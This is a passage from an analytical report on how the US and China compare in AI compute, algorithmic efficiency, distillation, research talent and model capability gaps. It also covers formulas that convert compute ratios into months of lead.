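Methods spread most easily through published papers and recipes. Patel and Han used only public recipes and public text, so any laboratory in the world could have achieved the same 44-fold gain. Models whose weights anyone can download also spread the benefits of a method, because users don't have to repeat the training. Engineers take unpublished methods with them when they change employers, and nobody outside the firms can measure how often that happens.

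Secrecy slows the spread of new methods, but often not for long. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. By December, DeepSeek had described its own reasoning model in its paper on V3.

Distillation lets a developer transfer a stronger model's abilities to its own model without knowing how the stronger one was built. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. These answers contain much more useful training material per word than ordinary web pages, so the second model can learn from far less text.

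DeepSeek distilled the reasoning of its own R1 model into V3 during the last stage of training, which took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours. That total apparently omits the computation used to develop R1. The same problem arises between countries. If a Chinese laboratory distils an American model, its training run looks very efficient partly because the American developer's chips did some of the computation.

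### The 2026 dispute over distillation

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Reuters reported that an unnamed American official described distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

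In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Laboratories everywhere do use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, but the American complaint is about using a competitor's model in violation of its terms. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several.

No public measurement supports either account of how much distillation matters, and each side benefits from its own. American officials can blame distillation instead of weak export controls, while Chinese developers would rather have credit for their engineering. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report supports the Chinese side on one narrow point. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, which saves arithmetic no matter who wrote the training text, so distillation can't explain all of DeepSeek's efficiency. But the report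 covers distillation only from R1 and can't show what other Chinese companies did with American models in 2026.

How long an efficiency estimate stays valid depends partly on whether the gains came from better design or from training on a foreign model's answers. A laboratory that learned a better design keeps it, but one that relies on a foreign model could lose part of its advantage if the model's owner found a way to block the practice. The rate at which Chinese models improved after such a block would be better evidence of their reliance on foreign models than statements from the US or Chinese government.

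### Countries A and B with better methods

If A's engineers need half as much computation as B's to get the same result, A's algorithmic efficiency is 2 relative to B's.

| | Delivered compute (H100e) | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 18,500 | 2 | about 37,000 |
| Country B | 56,000 | 1 | 56,000 |

B's lead falls from 3 times to about 1.5. A would have to be three times as efficient as B to match it, which is about a year's progress at the working rate. If A published its method and B adopted it, B would have 112,000 and its lead would return to 3 times.

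## Accounting for people and organizations

People develop better methods and supply much of the skill needed to run a large cluster. Well-run training jobs get two to four times as much useful computation from each chip as badly tuned ones, so two companies with identical clusters could differ by that much even if they used the same model design.

Few engineers have been able to learn this work at the largest scale. At the H100's release price, 100,000 H100s cost $3.4 billion. In August 2024 the largest AI site in the world had only 80,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), so nobody has much more than two years' experience with a larger one.

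Much of what these engineers know is also unwritten. A paper usually describes the design that worked and leaves out most of the ones that failed. It rarely explains how the team could tell that a training run was going wrong, or how far back to restart it, and companies have little reason to teach this to competitors. The knowledge stays with people who have worked together for a while. At DeepSeek, 31 people are credited on all seven of its main papers, according to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. Nobody has a good way to separate the value of that shared experience from that of the company's chips and methods.

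Besides researchers, *The Weakest Link*, by the American advocacy group ARI, lists the engineers who build software for experiments, those who keep big clusters running and those who turn models into products. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 from 2020, but its technology reached a mass audience only in late 2022, when ChatGPT made it easy to use and gained a million users in five days. ARI found too little data to compare countries' cluster engineers or product engineers, so nearly all the published talent figures are about researchers.

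### Counting conference authors

The best-known figures on AI talent count researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes how MacroPolo, a think tank, made its count for the 2022 conference. MacroPolo drew 186 papers at random and looked up their 867 authors on LinkedIn and personal websites. It recorded where each person earned a first degree, went to graduate school and worked, and where their employer had its headquarters. The margin of error was 7 percentage points.

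MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China took over the count. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), the data came from researchers' self-reported career histories on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions. Carnegie's team processed the histories with AI tools and had people check the results.

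| NeurIPS conference | Authors with a first degree from China | Authors working in China | Authors working in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025 | 57% | 41% | 34% |

The trend is far larger than the margin of error, but individual figures are uncertain. For 2022, Carnegie China reports 46 percent working in the United States and 27 percent in China. These differ by a few points from the figures in the table, which come from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). The 2025 sample is much bigger, which reduces random error, but it may over-represent people who fill in their profiles. The Economist counted the 2025 authors itself and found that 51 percent had started out in China, six points below Carnegie's figure, according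 to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) (roughly, "US media: nearly 60 percent of top AI talent took first degrees in China, and 41 percent end up working there").

Rankings of institutions are even less reliable. Carnegie puts Peking University first, Tsinghua second and South Korea's KAIST third. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes a ranking with Google second and Peking third. The rankings may differ because of how they share credit among authors. MacroPolo divided credit for each paper equally among its authors, while a headcount favours institutions whose papers have long author lists.

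Some figures in circulation are probably wrong. *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, an unsigned website labelled "Version 3.0", gives the share of China-educated researchers who still work in China as 11 percent, while Carnegie's figure is 69 percent. The website also lists 59 percent of elite researchers as working at American institutions. Both of the website's figures match MacroPolo's for 2019, when 11 percent of *all* authors worked in China, so somebody may have copied old figures and mislabelled one of them.

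### Three ways to assign a researcher to a country

Assigning people to countries raises the same problem as assigning chips. He Kaiming studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, where he and his colleagues wrote the paper on ResNet, a design for very deep neural networks. Nature found the paper to be the most cited of this century in any research field. He Kaiming is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. Counting researchers by first degree puts him in China. Counting by workplace puts him in China when he did his best-known work and in the United States now, and counting by employer's headquarters puts him in the United States both times.

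Comparisons between countries depend heavily on whether authors are counted by first degree or by workplace. China leads the United States 57 percent to 13 percent among the 2025 authors by first degree, but only 41 to 34 by workplace. Most of the difference comes from migration. Carnegie found that 89 percent of American-educated authors work in the United States, but they make up only about 12 of the 34 points, so roughly two-thirds of the authors working there took their first degree elsewhere. China still has a net loss of 1,729 researchers in Carnegie's sample, while the United States has a net gain of 2,145.

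Counting AI researchers by where they work is the better way to judge what a country can build this year. For the next decade, it is more useful to count them by where they earned their first degree, provided the graduates stay.

Counts of researchers, like counts of GPUs, mislead when they ignore differences in quality. A broader count from the data company Digital Science, cited by 凤凰网, puts active AI researchers at 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States, or 3.6 to 1. MacroPolo warns that citation studies tend to give China a much larger share when they lower the bar for inclusion. It traced all 955 authors chosen to give talks at the 2022 conference, about the top 2 percent of the field, and found that far more of them worked in the United States than in any other country.

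### Who left the United States and who stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had studied in China and were then working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

A head count shows only ten departures out of a hundred, but a single departure can matter as much as a laboratory. Of the ten people who left, five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology firms and two started companies. One of those two founders is Yang Zhilin, who started Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models.

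The study also doesn't cover people who never moved. That group seems to have grown, since Carnegie found that the share of China-educated authors working in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports nearly the same share for 2025, based on The Economist's count, and less than half that share for 2019.

DeepSeek's staff fit this pattern. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied the people who wrote the company's papers. The Hoover Institution published their update, which covers 356 people, in June 2026. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among all 356, the share would be 65 percent if the other 85 had all stayed in China and 41 percent if none had.

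Eighty of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers had an American affiliation at some point, and most of them are now in China. Zegart and Johnston treat this as a failure of American retention. They may be right, but a study of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company was bound to find mostly people who went back. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better evidence of how many return, because it starts from people in America. The DeepSeek sample is more useful for showing that a strong laboratory can hire most of its people at home.

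### Staff who don't publish

Conference papers miss people at laboratories that keep their work private, much as cluster databases miss the machines of companies that disclose little. One case shows the size of the distortion. According to KrASIA, 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, and Carnegie's figure for first degrees rose by four points by 2025, which would make it about 42 percent. But The Economist found that only 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had any degree from a Chinese university. At Meta's superintelligence laboratory, half of the original team came from China, according to a leaked list.

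NeurIPS authors don't closely resemble the staff of AI labs such as OpenAI. OpenAI's list of contributors may include many engineers who know how to run very large computing jobs but would never submit a conference paper. An analyst therefore can't use conference data to count how many such engineers a country has.

### How much talent explains

China is the most useful test because it has far fewer chips than the United States but nearly as good models. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says that American computing power helps keep the best American models slightly ahead, but that their lead narrowed dramatically in 2025.

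The compute behind leading models grows fivefold a year, so the eight-month gap that DoNews cites corresponds to a 2.9-to-1 deficit in compute. China's actual deficit is about 7 to 1, which implies that Chinese developers got about 2.4 times as much from each unit of compute. If results rose in proportion to the number of researchers, China's 1.2-to-1 lead among conference authors would still leave a factor of 2 to explain, while the 3.6-to-1 lead that Digital Science reports would be more than enough. Nobody knows whether results do rise in proportion, and distillation or the concentration of chips on a few runs could explain the whole 2.4-fold difference without any contribution from talent.

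Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that leading Chinese developers have repeatedly named access to compute as a core constraint. They have a motive to stress this because they want the export controls lifted, but one would also expect it from companies with plenty of good engineers and too few chips. ARI argues that an AI system is only as strong as its weakest input. Taken literally, that would mean China's extra researchers add nothing until it gets more chips, which seems too strong given how small the gap in models is.

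South Korea and Singapore have talent without leading models. South Korea keeps 77 percent of the researchers it educates, the highest rate after America's, and two Singaporean universities are in Carnegie's top twenty. Yet JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes AI competition as "fundamentally a two-country race". South Korea and Singapore are small, though, and a high-ranking university is not the same as a large workforce. Malaysia has a great many chips and no leading model, but foreign companies such as ByteDance use much of that capacity, so its case is better evidence of the importance of who controls the chips than of the importance of talent.

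Money is a strong rival explanation for America's lead. JPMorganChase estimates that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 and calls the country's advantage in capital overwhelming. Because that money buys both chips and researchers, their effects are hard to separate. Customers matter too, and Sheehan and Zhuang point out that Google and Meta have far larger and more varied user bases abroad than their Chinese competitors. China may have the advantage in data. ARI counts at least 47 copyright lawsuits over AI training in America and about five in China, and thinks Chinese firms can collect material more freely.

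### AI agents as researchers

All of these counts assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents did best at watching training runs, where they succeeded 79 percent of the time, and that they failed 75 percent of the time at writing complex code for serving models. So agents already do some of the work of keeping a big cluster healthy, but much less of the work of making it fast.

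A 46 percent success rate doesn't mean that agents can replace 46 percent of researchers. If a researcher's job consisted entirely of such tasks and checking the agents' work took no time, the researcher would have to do only the remaining 54 percent and could complete 1.85 times as much work. If checking each answer takes a fifth as long as doing the task, the researcher spends 20 percent of the old time checking and 54 percent redoing failures, and the gain falls to 1.35 times. Real jobs also differ from this example because much of the work, such as deciding what to study, takes longer than four hours, and researchers presumably give agents the tasks they expect them to manage.

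AI agents run on chips, so a laboratory can use compute to add research labour. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 1,200 chip-hours, or 50 H100s running around the clock for one person. The actual number of chips is probably lower, because list prices include a profit. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, nearly ten times the median.

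If this continues, a country with many chips and few researchers has the most to gain, and chip counts become a somewhat better guide to capability. The same chips would have to run both the agents and the experiments they propose, which would make chips even scarcer for a country like China. ARI raises another possibility, that companies will need fewer junior engineers and compete harder for the rare people who can direct the work.

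A country that rents its AI agents from abroad can also lose them faster than it could lose its researchers. According to Rhodium, an export-control shutdown cut off every user of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch in 2026, after someone found a way around the model's safeguards. Freely downloadable models avoid that risk, and many of the strongest ones are Chinese.

### Countries A and B with their people

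No accepted factor converts talent into compute, so A's effective compute stays at about 37,000 H100e and B's at 56,000. Suppose A has three times as many researchers as B. If results rise in proportion to the number of researchers, A leads 2 to 1. If they rise with its square root, A leads by about 14 percent. If chips are the only bottleneck, B keeps its lead of 1.5 to 1. The evidence from China is not precise enough to show which of these cases is right.

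A separate multiplier for talent would also count part of its effect twice, because the tally already includes that part. B's engineers write better software, so B's chips reach a higher fraction of their rated speed, and A's researchers found methods that need half the computation.

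## Using compute figures in forecasts

Forecasters often turn a ratio of computing power into a lead in time, such as "America is a year ahead". If both countries' effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the one behind reaches its rival's present level after a fixed delay:

months of lead = 12 × ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a ratio of 10 and tenfold yearly growth, the lead is 12 months, because the country behind needs one year's growth to cover a tenfold gap. Each doubling of the ratio adds 3.6 months at tenfold growth and 6 months at fourfold growth, whether the ratio goes from 2 to 4 or from 20 to 40.

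Country B has about 56,000 units of effective compute and country A about 37,000, a ratio of roughly 1.5. B is therefore about 2 months ahead if compute grows tenfold a year and 3.6 months ahead if it grows fourfold. Going by the announced chip counts, A had a 3 to 1 lead, which by the same formula would put it ahead by 5.7 months at tenfold growth or 9.5 months at fourfold. An official who relied on the announcements would have overestimated A's position by 8 to 13 months.

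### The formula applied to the United States and China

The growth factor is the growth in computing power multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency, because both raise effective compute. Since 2022, the world's stock of computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year and efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year. The compute behind leading models has grown faster, at fivefold a year, which gives a factor of fifteen with the same efficiency gains. A factor of four describes a slower future in which compute and efficiency each double every year.

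| What is compared | American lead | Months at 4× growth | Months at 10× growth | Months at 15× growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that each country's firms can use | 6 to 1 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Chips on each country's soil | 7 to 1 | 17 | 10 | 9 |
| Chips that each country's firms own | 13 to 1 | 22 | 13 | 11 |
| Largest single site | 14 to 1 | 23 | 14 | 12 |

If progress in AI slowed sharply while the ratio of chips stayed the same, America's lead, measured in months, would grow, even though the difference between the two countries' models would not.

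The formula should include efficiency growth only if both countries get new methods at about the same time. Leaving it out cuts the growth factor from fifteen to five, which lengthens the 7-to-1 lead to 14 months and makes Chinese laboratories appear to get more than twice as much from each chip as American ones. With fifteenfold growth, an eight-month gap between models corresponds to a ratio of about 6 to 1, close to the 7-to-1 lead, so talent or frugality would explain very little.

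### Measured gaps between models

Epoch AI measures the gap between American and Chinese models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. For each day, it takes the score of the best Chinese model and finds how long ago the best American model was last at that level, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged 7 months. It ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

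The measured gap depends on release dates. In December 2025 the best Chinese models scored about 145, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April, so the gap was about eight months. It would have grown by a month every month until a Chinese developer released a better model.

In Epoch's data, a model's score is also only loosely related to its training compute. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 and OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, less than a seventh as much, yet GPT-5 scored 150 and Grok 4 scored 147. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch rates the two American compute estimates as speculative, but they are unlikely to be wrong by enough to close the hundredfold gap between Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

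In April 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026), the same figure that DoNews cites. CAISI used a method from school testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between a model's ability and a question's difficulty. It chose its tests before seeing any results and gave equal weight to each of five subjects.

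On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only about two months old. The difference between two months and eight comes from the choice of tests:

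| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Moving programs to another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
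| Hard hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Both models score near the maximum on the mathematics contests, so their scores don't distinguish them. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks typically saturate this way within one to three years. The large gaps are on hard tests, two of which DeepSeek could not have trained on because their questions aren't public.

Percentage gaps are harder still to use in a forecast. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put Chinese models 6 percent behind US models in June 2026, compared with 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Converting this gap into months requires knowing how fast the scores were rising. The gap would also be smaller on a test suite full of saturated mathematics contests than on one made up of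 program-translation tasks.

### The surprise of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the usual view that China trails the U.S. by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

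K3 did less well in official tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, tested K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. The evaluators warn that their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it relies on that one test.

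Mowshowitz says in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI score fell exactly on the Chinese trend line. If so, a forecaster who had extended the line would have done better than the analysts Fortune describes. Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency in November, after K3, still put the American lead at six to nine months.

A gap between models can also shrink in months while staying the same in ability, if models start improving faster. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. In 2025 the best American models took about seven months to improve by 7 points, from o3 to Gemini 3 Pro. A four-month gap in 2026 may therefore represent as large a difference in ability as an eight-month gap did a year earlier.

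### Why the gap is only months

Effective compute grows so fast that a sevenfold advantage amounts to less than a year of growth. A country's lead in AI capability also depends on how much of its compute goes into its best model and how quickly its rivals can copy what that model's developers learned.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of AI development in which China stays three to six months behind America through 2028. In *Why America Wins*, the group estimated that America had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, and expected those shares to hold through 2027. If compute grows tenfold a year, that 5 to 1 ratio gives America a lead of 8.4 months, longer than the three to six months in the scenario.

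The group explains that no company has all of its country's chips. It put Google at about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI at 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek at barely 1 percent. In the scenario, China gathers two-thirds of its compute, or 10 percent of the world's, into a single project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent. The relevant ratio, between the two projects, is therefore 1.5 to 2. The formula then gives a lead of 2.1 to 3.6 months at tenfold annual growth and 3.5 to 6 months at fourfold, close to the scenario's range.

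The group calls its assumptions conservative, since China would have to pool nearly all its compute quickly while American companies pooled almost none. The assumption about shares has held up for the chips that Chinese firms can use, which ChinaTalk put at 14 percent of the world total for the end of 2025, but not for the chips they own, about 5 percent.

The scenario's second reason is that methods leak between companies. The group thinks these leaks keep all the big companies in both countries within about a year of each other, and that a crackdown severe enough to stop the leaks would slow the research.

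It also argues that a country with less compute can't make up for it with talent, because researchers need chips to test ideas. In its model, a thousandfold increase in the research workforce, with every AI researcher as good as the best humans, speeds progress up only 25-fold. It concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times barely matters by comparison. That conclusion is too strong. If research speed rises as a power of the number of researchers, a 25-fold gain from a thousandfold increase implies a 1.4-fold gain from doubling the workforce and 1.9-fold from quadrupling it. Some of the 25-fold gain comes from quality instead of numbers, so the true effect is smaller, but even a 1.3-fold speedup would add up over several years.

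Distillation would also hold the gap steady, because a laboratory can't distil a stronger model until that model is out, and then needs a few months to do it. Its lag would depend more on the American release schedule than on its own supply of chips. One could test this by checking whether the lag changes when the compute ratio does, but the ratio would have to change a lot, since even a doubling should add only about 3.6 months to the lag.

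China has also had enough chips for individual runs. CSIS expects this to become harder because, on current trends, a single leading model will need millions of GPUs by 2030. The formula assumes that the country that is behind can always run the same training job later. If no Chinese site or group of linked sites is large enough to run the job, the delay lasts until somebody builds one.

### The "10x advantage"

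*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American lead in total compute. It converts this to a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation, where a generation is a step like that from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By the formula, a one-year lead implies tenfold yearly growth, and a two-year lead implies 3.2-fold yearly growth. The measured gap has been seven or eight months, so the essay's range looks too long, either because the true ratio is smaller or because growth has been faster.

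The essay uses the ratio to judge policies. It estimates that the main American proposals for AI safety laws would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training, cutting a tenfold lead to about 9.8-fold. Under the formula, that is a loss of three to six days. The conclusion holds even if the added cost is ten times higher, which would make the loss a month or two.

Chip exports matter much more. The essay uses estimates by the Institute for Progress of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, America would add 10 times as much, and if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China, about twice as much.

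These ratios compare how much compute each country adds in a year, but the formula uses the ratio of their total stocks. Suppose America starts the year with seven times China's compute and America's stock grows 2.6-fold.

| American additions compared with China's | Lead if one puts that ratio in the formula | Ratio of stocks a year later | Lead from the stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 to 1 | 18 months | 13 to 1 | 14 months |
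| 10 to 1 | 12 months | 8.6 to 1 | 11 months |
| 2 to 1 | 3.6 months | 2.8 to 1 | 5 months |

The last column uses tenfold growth. The last row is slightly too favourable to America, since chips sold to China would also slow the growth of America's own stock. Even so, the essay is right that export policy matters far more than the burden of safety rules. Going from the second row to the third shortens America's lead by about six months.

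Production figures mislead in the same way. Feith, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, cites Institute for Progress figures that put American production in 2026 at the equivalent of about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, against 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. This comparison leaves out most of the compute China can use, because chips made by Chinese firms provide only about a third of it by ChinaTalk's estimate. A forecaster who relied on the American figure being 43 to 111 times Huawei's could be misled into announcing a lead of 20 to 25 months.

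Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company's newest model is on average three months old with releases every six months, and six months old with releases every 12, so the average lag would grow by about three months. On ChinaTalk's figures, losing every rented chip would cut China's compute from 2.8 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), which adds 2.3 months at tenfold annual growth. The two estimates are close, though Moonshot may depend on foreign chips more than the average Chinese developer.

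### What a gap in months leaves out

Some researchers think compute is a better measure of the US lead over China than the gap between the two countries' models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US could slow the development of its most advanced models without losing its lead, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's compute, not being a few months ahead in research. With more compute, a country can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and more AI workers across the economy and, if needed, the military.

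The deployment half of this argument is strong. A logarithm suits training, because a country that is behind can reach the same level later, but it doesn't suit the number of AI agents at work on a given day, which is proportional to the compute that runs them. If America and China had the same model and used their chips equally well, America could run nine agents for every Chinese one, even though the measured gap would be zero months.

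RAND made a similar point in April 2025 and predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year while America kept its advantage in total compute. America did keep that advantage, but Chinese models didn't match American ones, since none had passed even o3 by December.

Unlike Parrack, Astral Codex Ten thinks China is most likely to lead in applications, because China is better at manufacturing and its government can push AI into factories, drones and schools over people's objections. Parrack is right if chips are what limits the use of AI. But if the limits are factories, rules and willing customers, a ninefold lead in compute could leave many American chips idle. The shortages of 2026, when American companies rationed access to their models, support Parrack's view for now.

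The formula assumes that both countries grow at the same rate. That assumption would fail if compute provides research labour, because the country with more compute should then improve its methods faster. Suppose America's effective compute grows tenfold a year and China's eightfold, from a starting ratio of 7 to 1. China needs 11.2 months to reach America's present level. A year later the ratio is 8.75 to 1, and China needs 12.5 months. The lead lengthens every year, though slowly at first, and much of the advantage disappears if American methods leak to China within months.

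Parrack also considers how the argument could fail, for example if China pooled its compute and America couldn't, or if export controls collapsed. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 likewise depend on policy. In one, democracies have a commanding lead, which Anthropic says requires tighter limits on chips and distillation and faster adoption of AI. In the other, China competes near the frontier. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would benefit from the policies it recommends.

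### Growth rates and their units

Forecasts also need a growth rate for the world's compute, and the published rates measure different things. Epoch AI's rate of 2.5-fold a year is how fast the amount added each quarter is growing, so the build-up is still accelerating. If the world has 20 million H100 equivalents and added 12 million last year, 2.5-fold growth would add 30 million next year and bring the total to 50 million. If additions stayed level, the total would reach 32 million.

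| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Total 8-bit speed of all AI chips, year to mid-2026 | 2.6× |
| Total 8-bit speed, average since 2022 | 3.3× |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× |
| Capacity to run AI agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6× |

The fourth row is Epoch AI's seven-month doubling time expressed as a yearly rate. Over two years, the world's compute grows 6.8-fold at the rate in the second row, and its capacity for agents grows 21-fold at the rate in the last row. A forecaster who started from 20 million H100e and applied the growth rate for agent capacity would predict more than 420 million H100e by the end of 2027, three times too many. Epoch expects the 4.6-fold yearly growth to slow, since much of it came from a single change of chip generation.

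The choice of unit can change which country appears to be gaining. China's official total grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026, slightly faster than the world's 8-bit speed, so China seems to have held its share in H100e. Customs data, however, suggest that the gap was widening. Measured by agent capacity, China probably lost ground because it lacked Nvidia's newest chips. If its agent capacity grew only as fast as the official total, its share of the world's capacity fell by about 40 percent that year, enough to turn a 7-to-1 ratio into nearly 12 to 1.

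Starting figures also need dates. The Decoder gives a world total of over 15 million H100e, and ChinaTalk estimates about 20 million. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the total would rise from 15 million to 20 million in less than four months, so the later date of ChinaTalk's data could explain the difference.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Each factor used to convert a chip count into effective compute has a range, and a forecast that multiplies only the middle values hides the uncertainty. The table uses China as its example because ChinaTalk published a range for the chips Chinese firms can use. The ranges for the other three factors are rough judgements because nobody has published any. The low figure for occupancy is close to what Reuters reported for half-empty halls in 2025, and the high figure is what a well-run training cluster achieves.

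| Term | Low | High | Factor either side of the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese firms can use (H100e) | 1.8 million | 4.8 million | 1.6 |
| Occupancy | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Fraction of rated 8-bit speed | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency compared with America's | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying the four low figures gives 27,000 H100e of effective compute, and multiplying the four high ones gives about 3.5 million, 128 times as much. That interval is too wide, because the four terms are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges.

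If the errors are independent, a better way to combine them is to take the logarithm of each factor in the last column, add the squares of the four logarithms, take the square root, and convert back from the logarithm. This gives a combined factor of 3.4 either side of a middle value of about 305,000 H100e, so the range runs from 90,000 to about 1 million. However, a country with fewer chips than expected probably uses them more of the time and searches harder for efficient methods. The errors would then be dependent, and the true range would be narrower.

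If ChinaTalk knew the number of Chinese chips exactly, the combined uncertainty factor would fall only from 3.4 to 3.1. Better estimates of how China uses its chips would narrow the forecast's range far more than a better count.

If we apply China's range to America's 6-to-1 lead in chips that firms can use, and treat America's own figures as certain, America has 1.8 to 20 times as much effective compute as China. At tenfold growth a year, that is a lead of 3 to 16 months. If growth could be anywhere from fourfold to fifteenfold, the lead is 2.5 to 26 months. The formula's logarithm makes the elevenfold range in compute look more manageable when converted to months, but nearly every estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models still falls within that range of months.

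If analysts overestimate the fraction of peak speed that all chips reach, they overestimate both countries' compute by the same factor, and the ratio between the two doesn't change. Analysts comparing countries therefore do better to estimate directly how much busier or better run one country's chips are than the other's.

Measured gaps between the countries' best models can narrow the range further. If effective compute grows tenfold to fifteenfold a year, a gap of seven or eight months corresponds to a ratio of between 4 and 6 to 1 in the effective compute behind those models. This is much tighter than the chip-based range of 1.8 to 20, but we can infer little about deployment from it, and distillation may have made the gap look smaller than the difference in compute.

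If each estimate of use is off by a quarter, B could have between 1.1 and 8.4 times as much delivered compute as A. Adjusting for A's better methods lowers that range to between 0.5 and 4.2, so at tenfold annual growth B could be anywhere from three months behind A to more than seven months ahead.

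## Judging laws and export rules that use compute thresholds

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most powerful AI need a specific cutoff, and several governments have based theirs on an amount of computation or chip performance. Under these rules, an error that would only widen the range of a forecast, such as a lead of 3 to 16 months, can change whether a company has legal duties or whether a chip may be exported.

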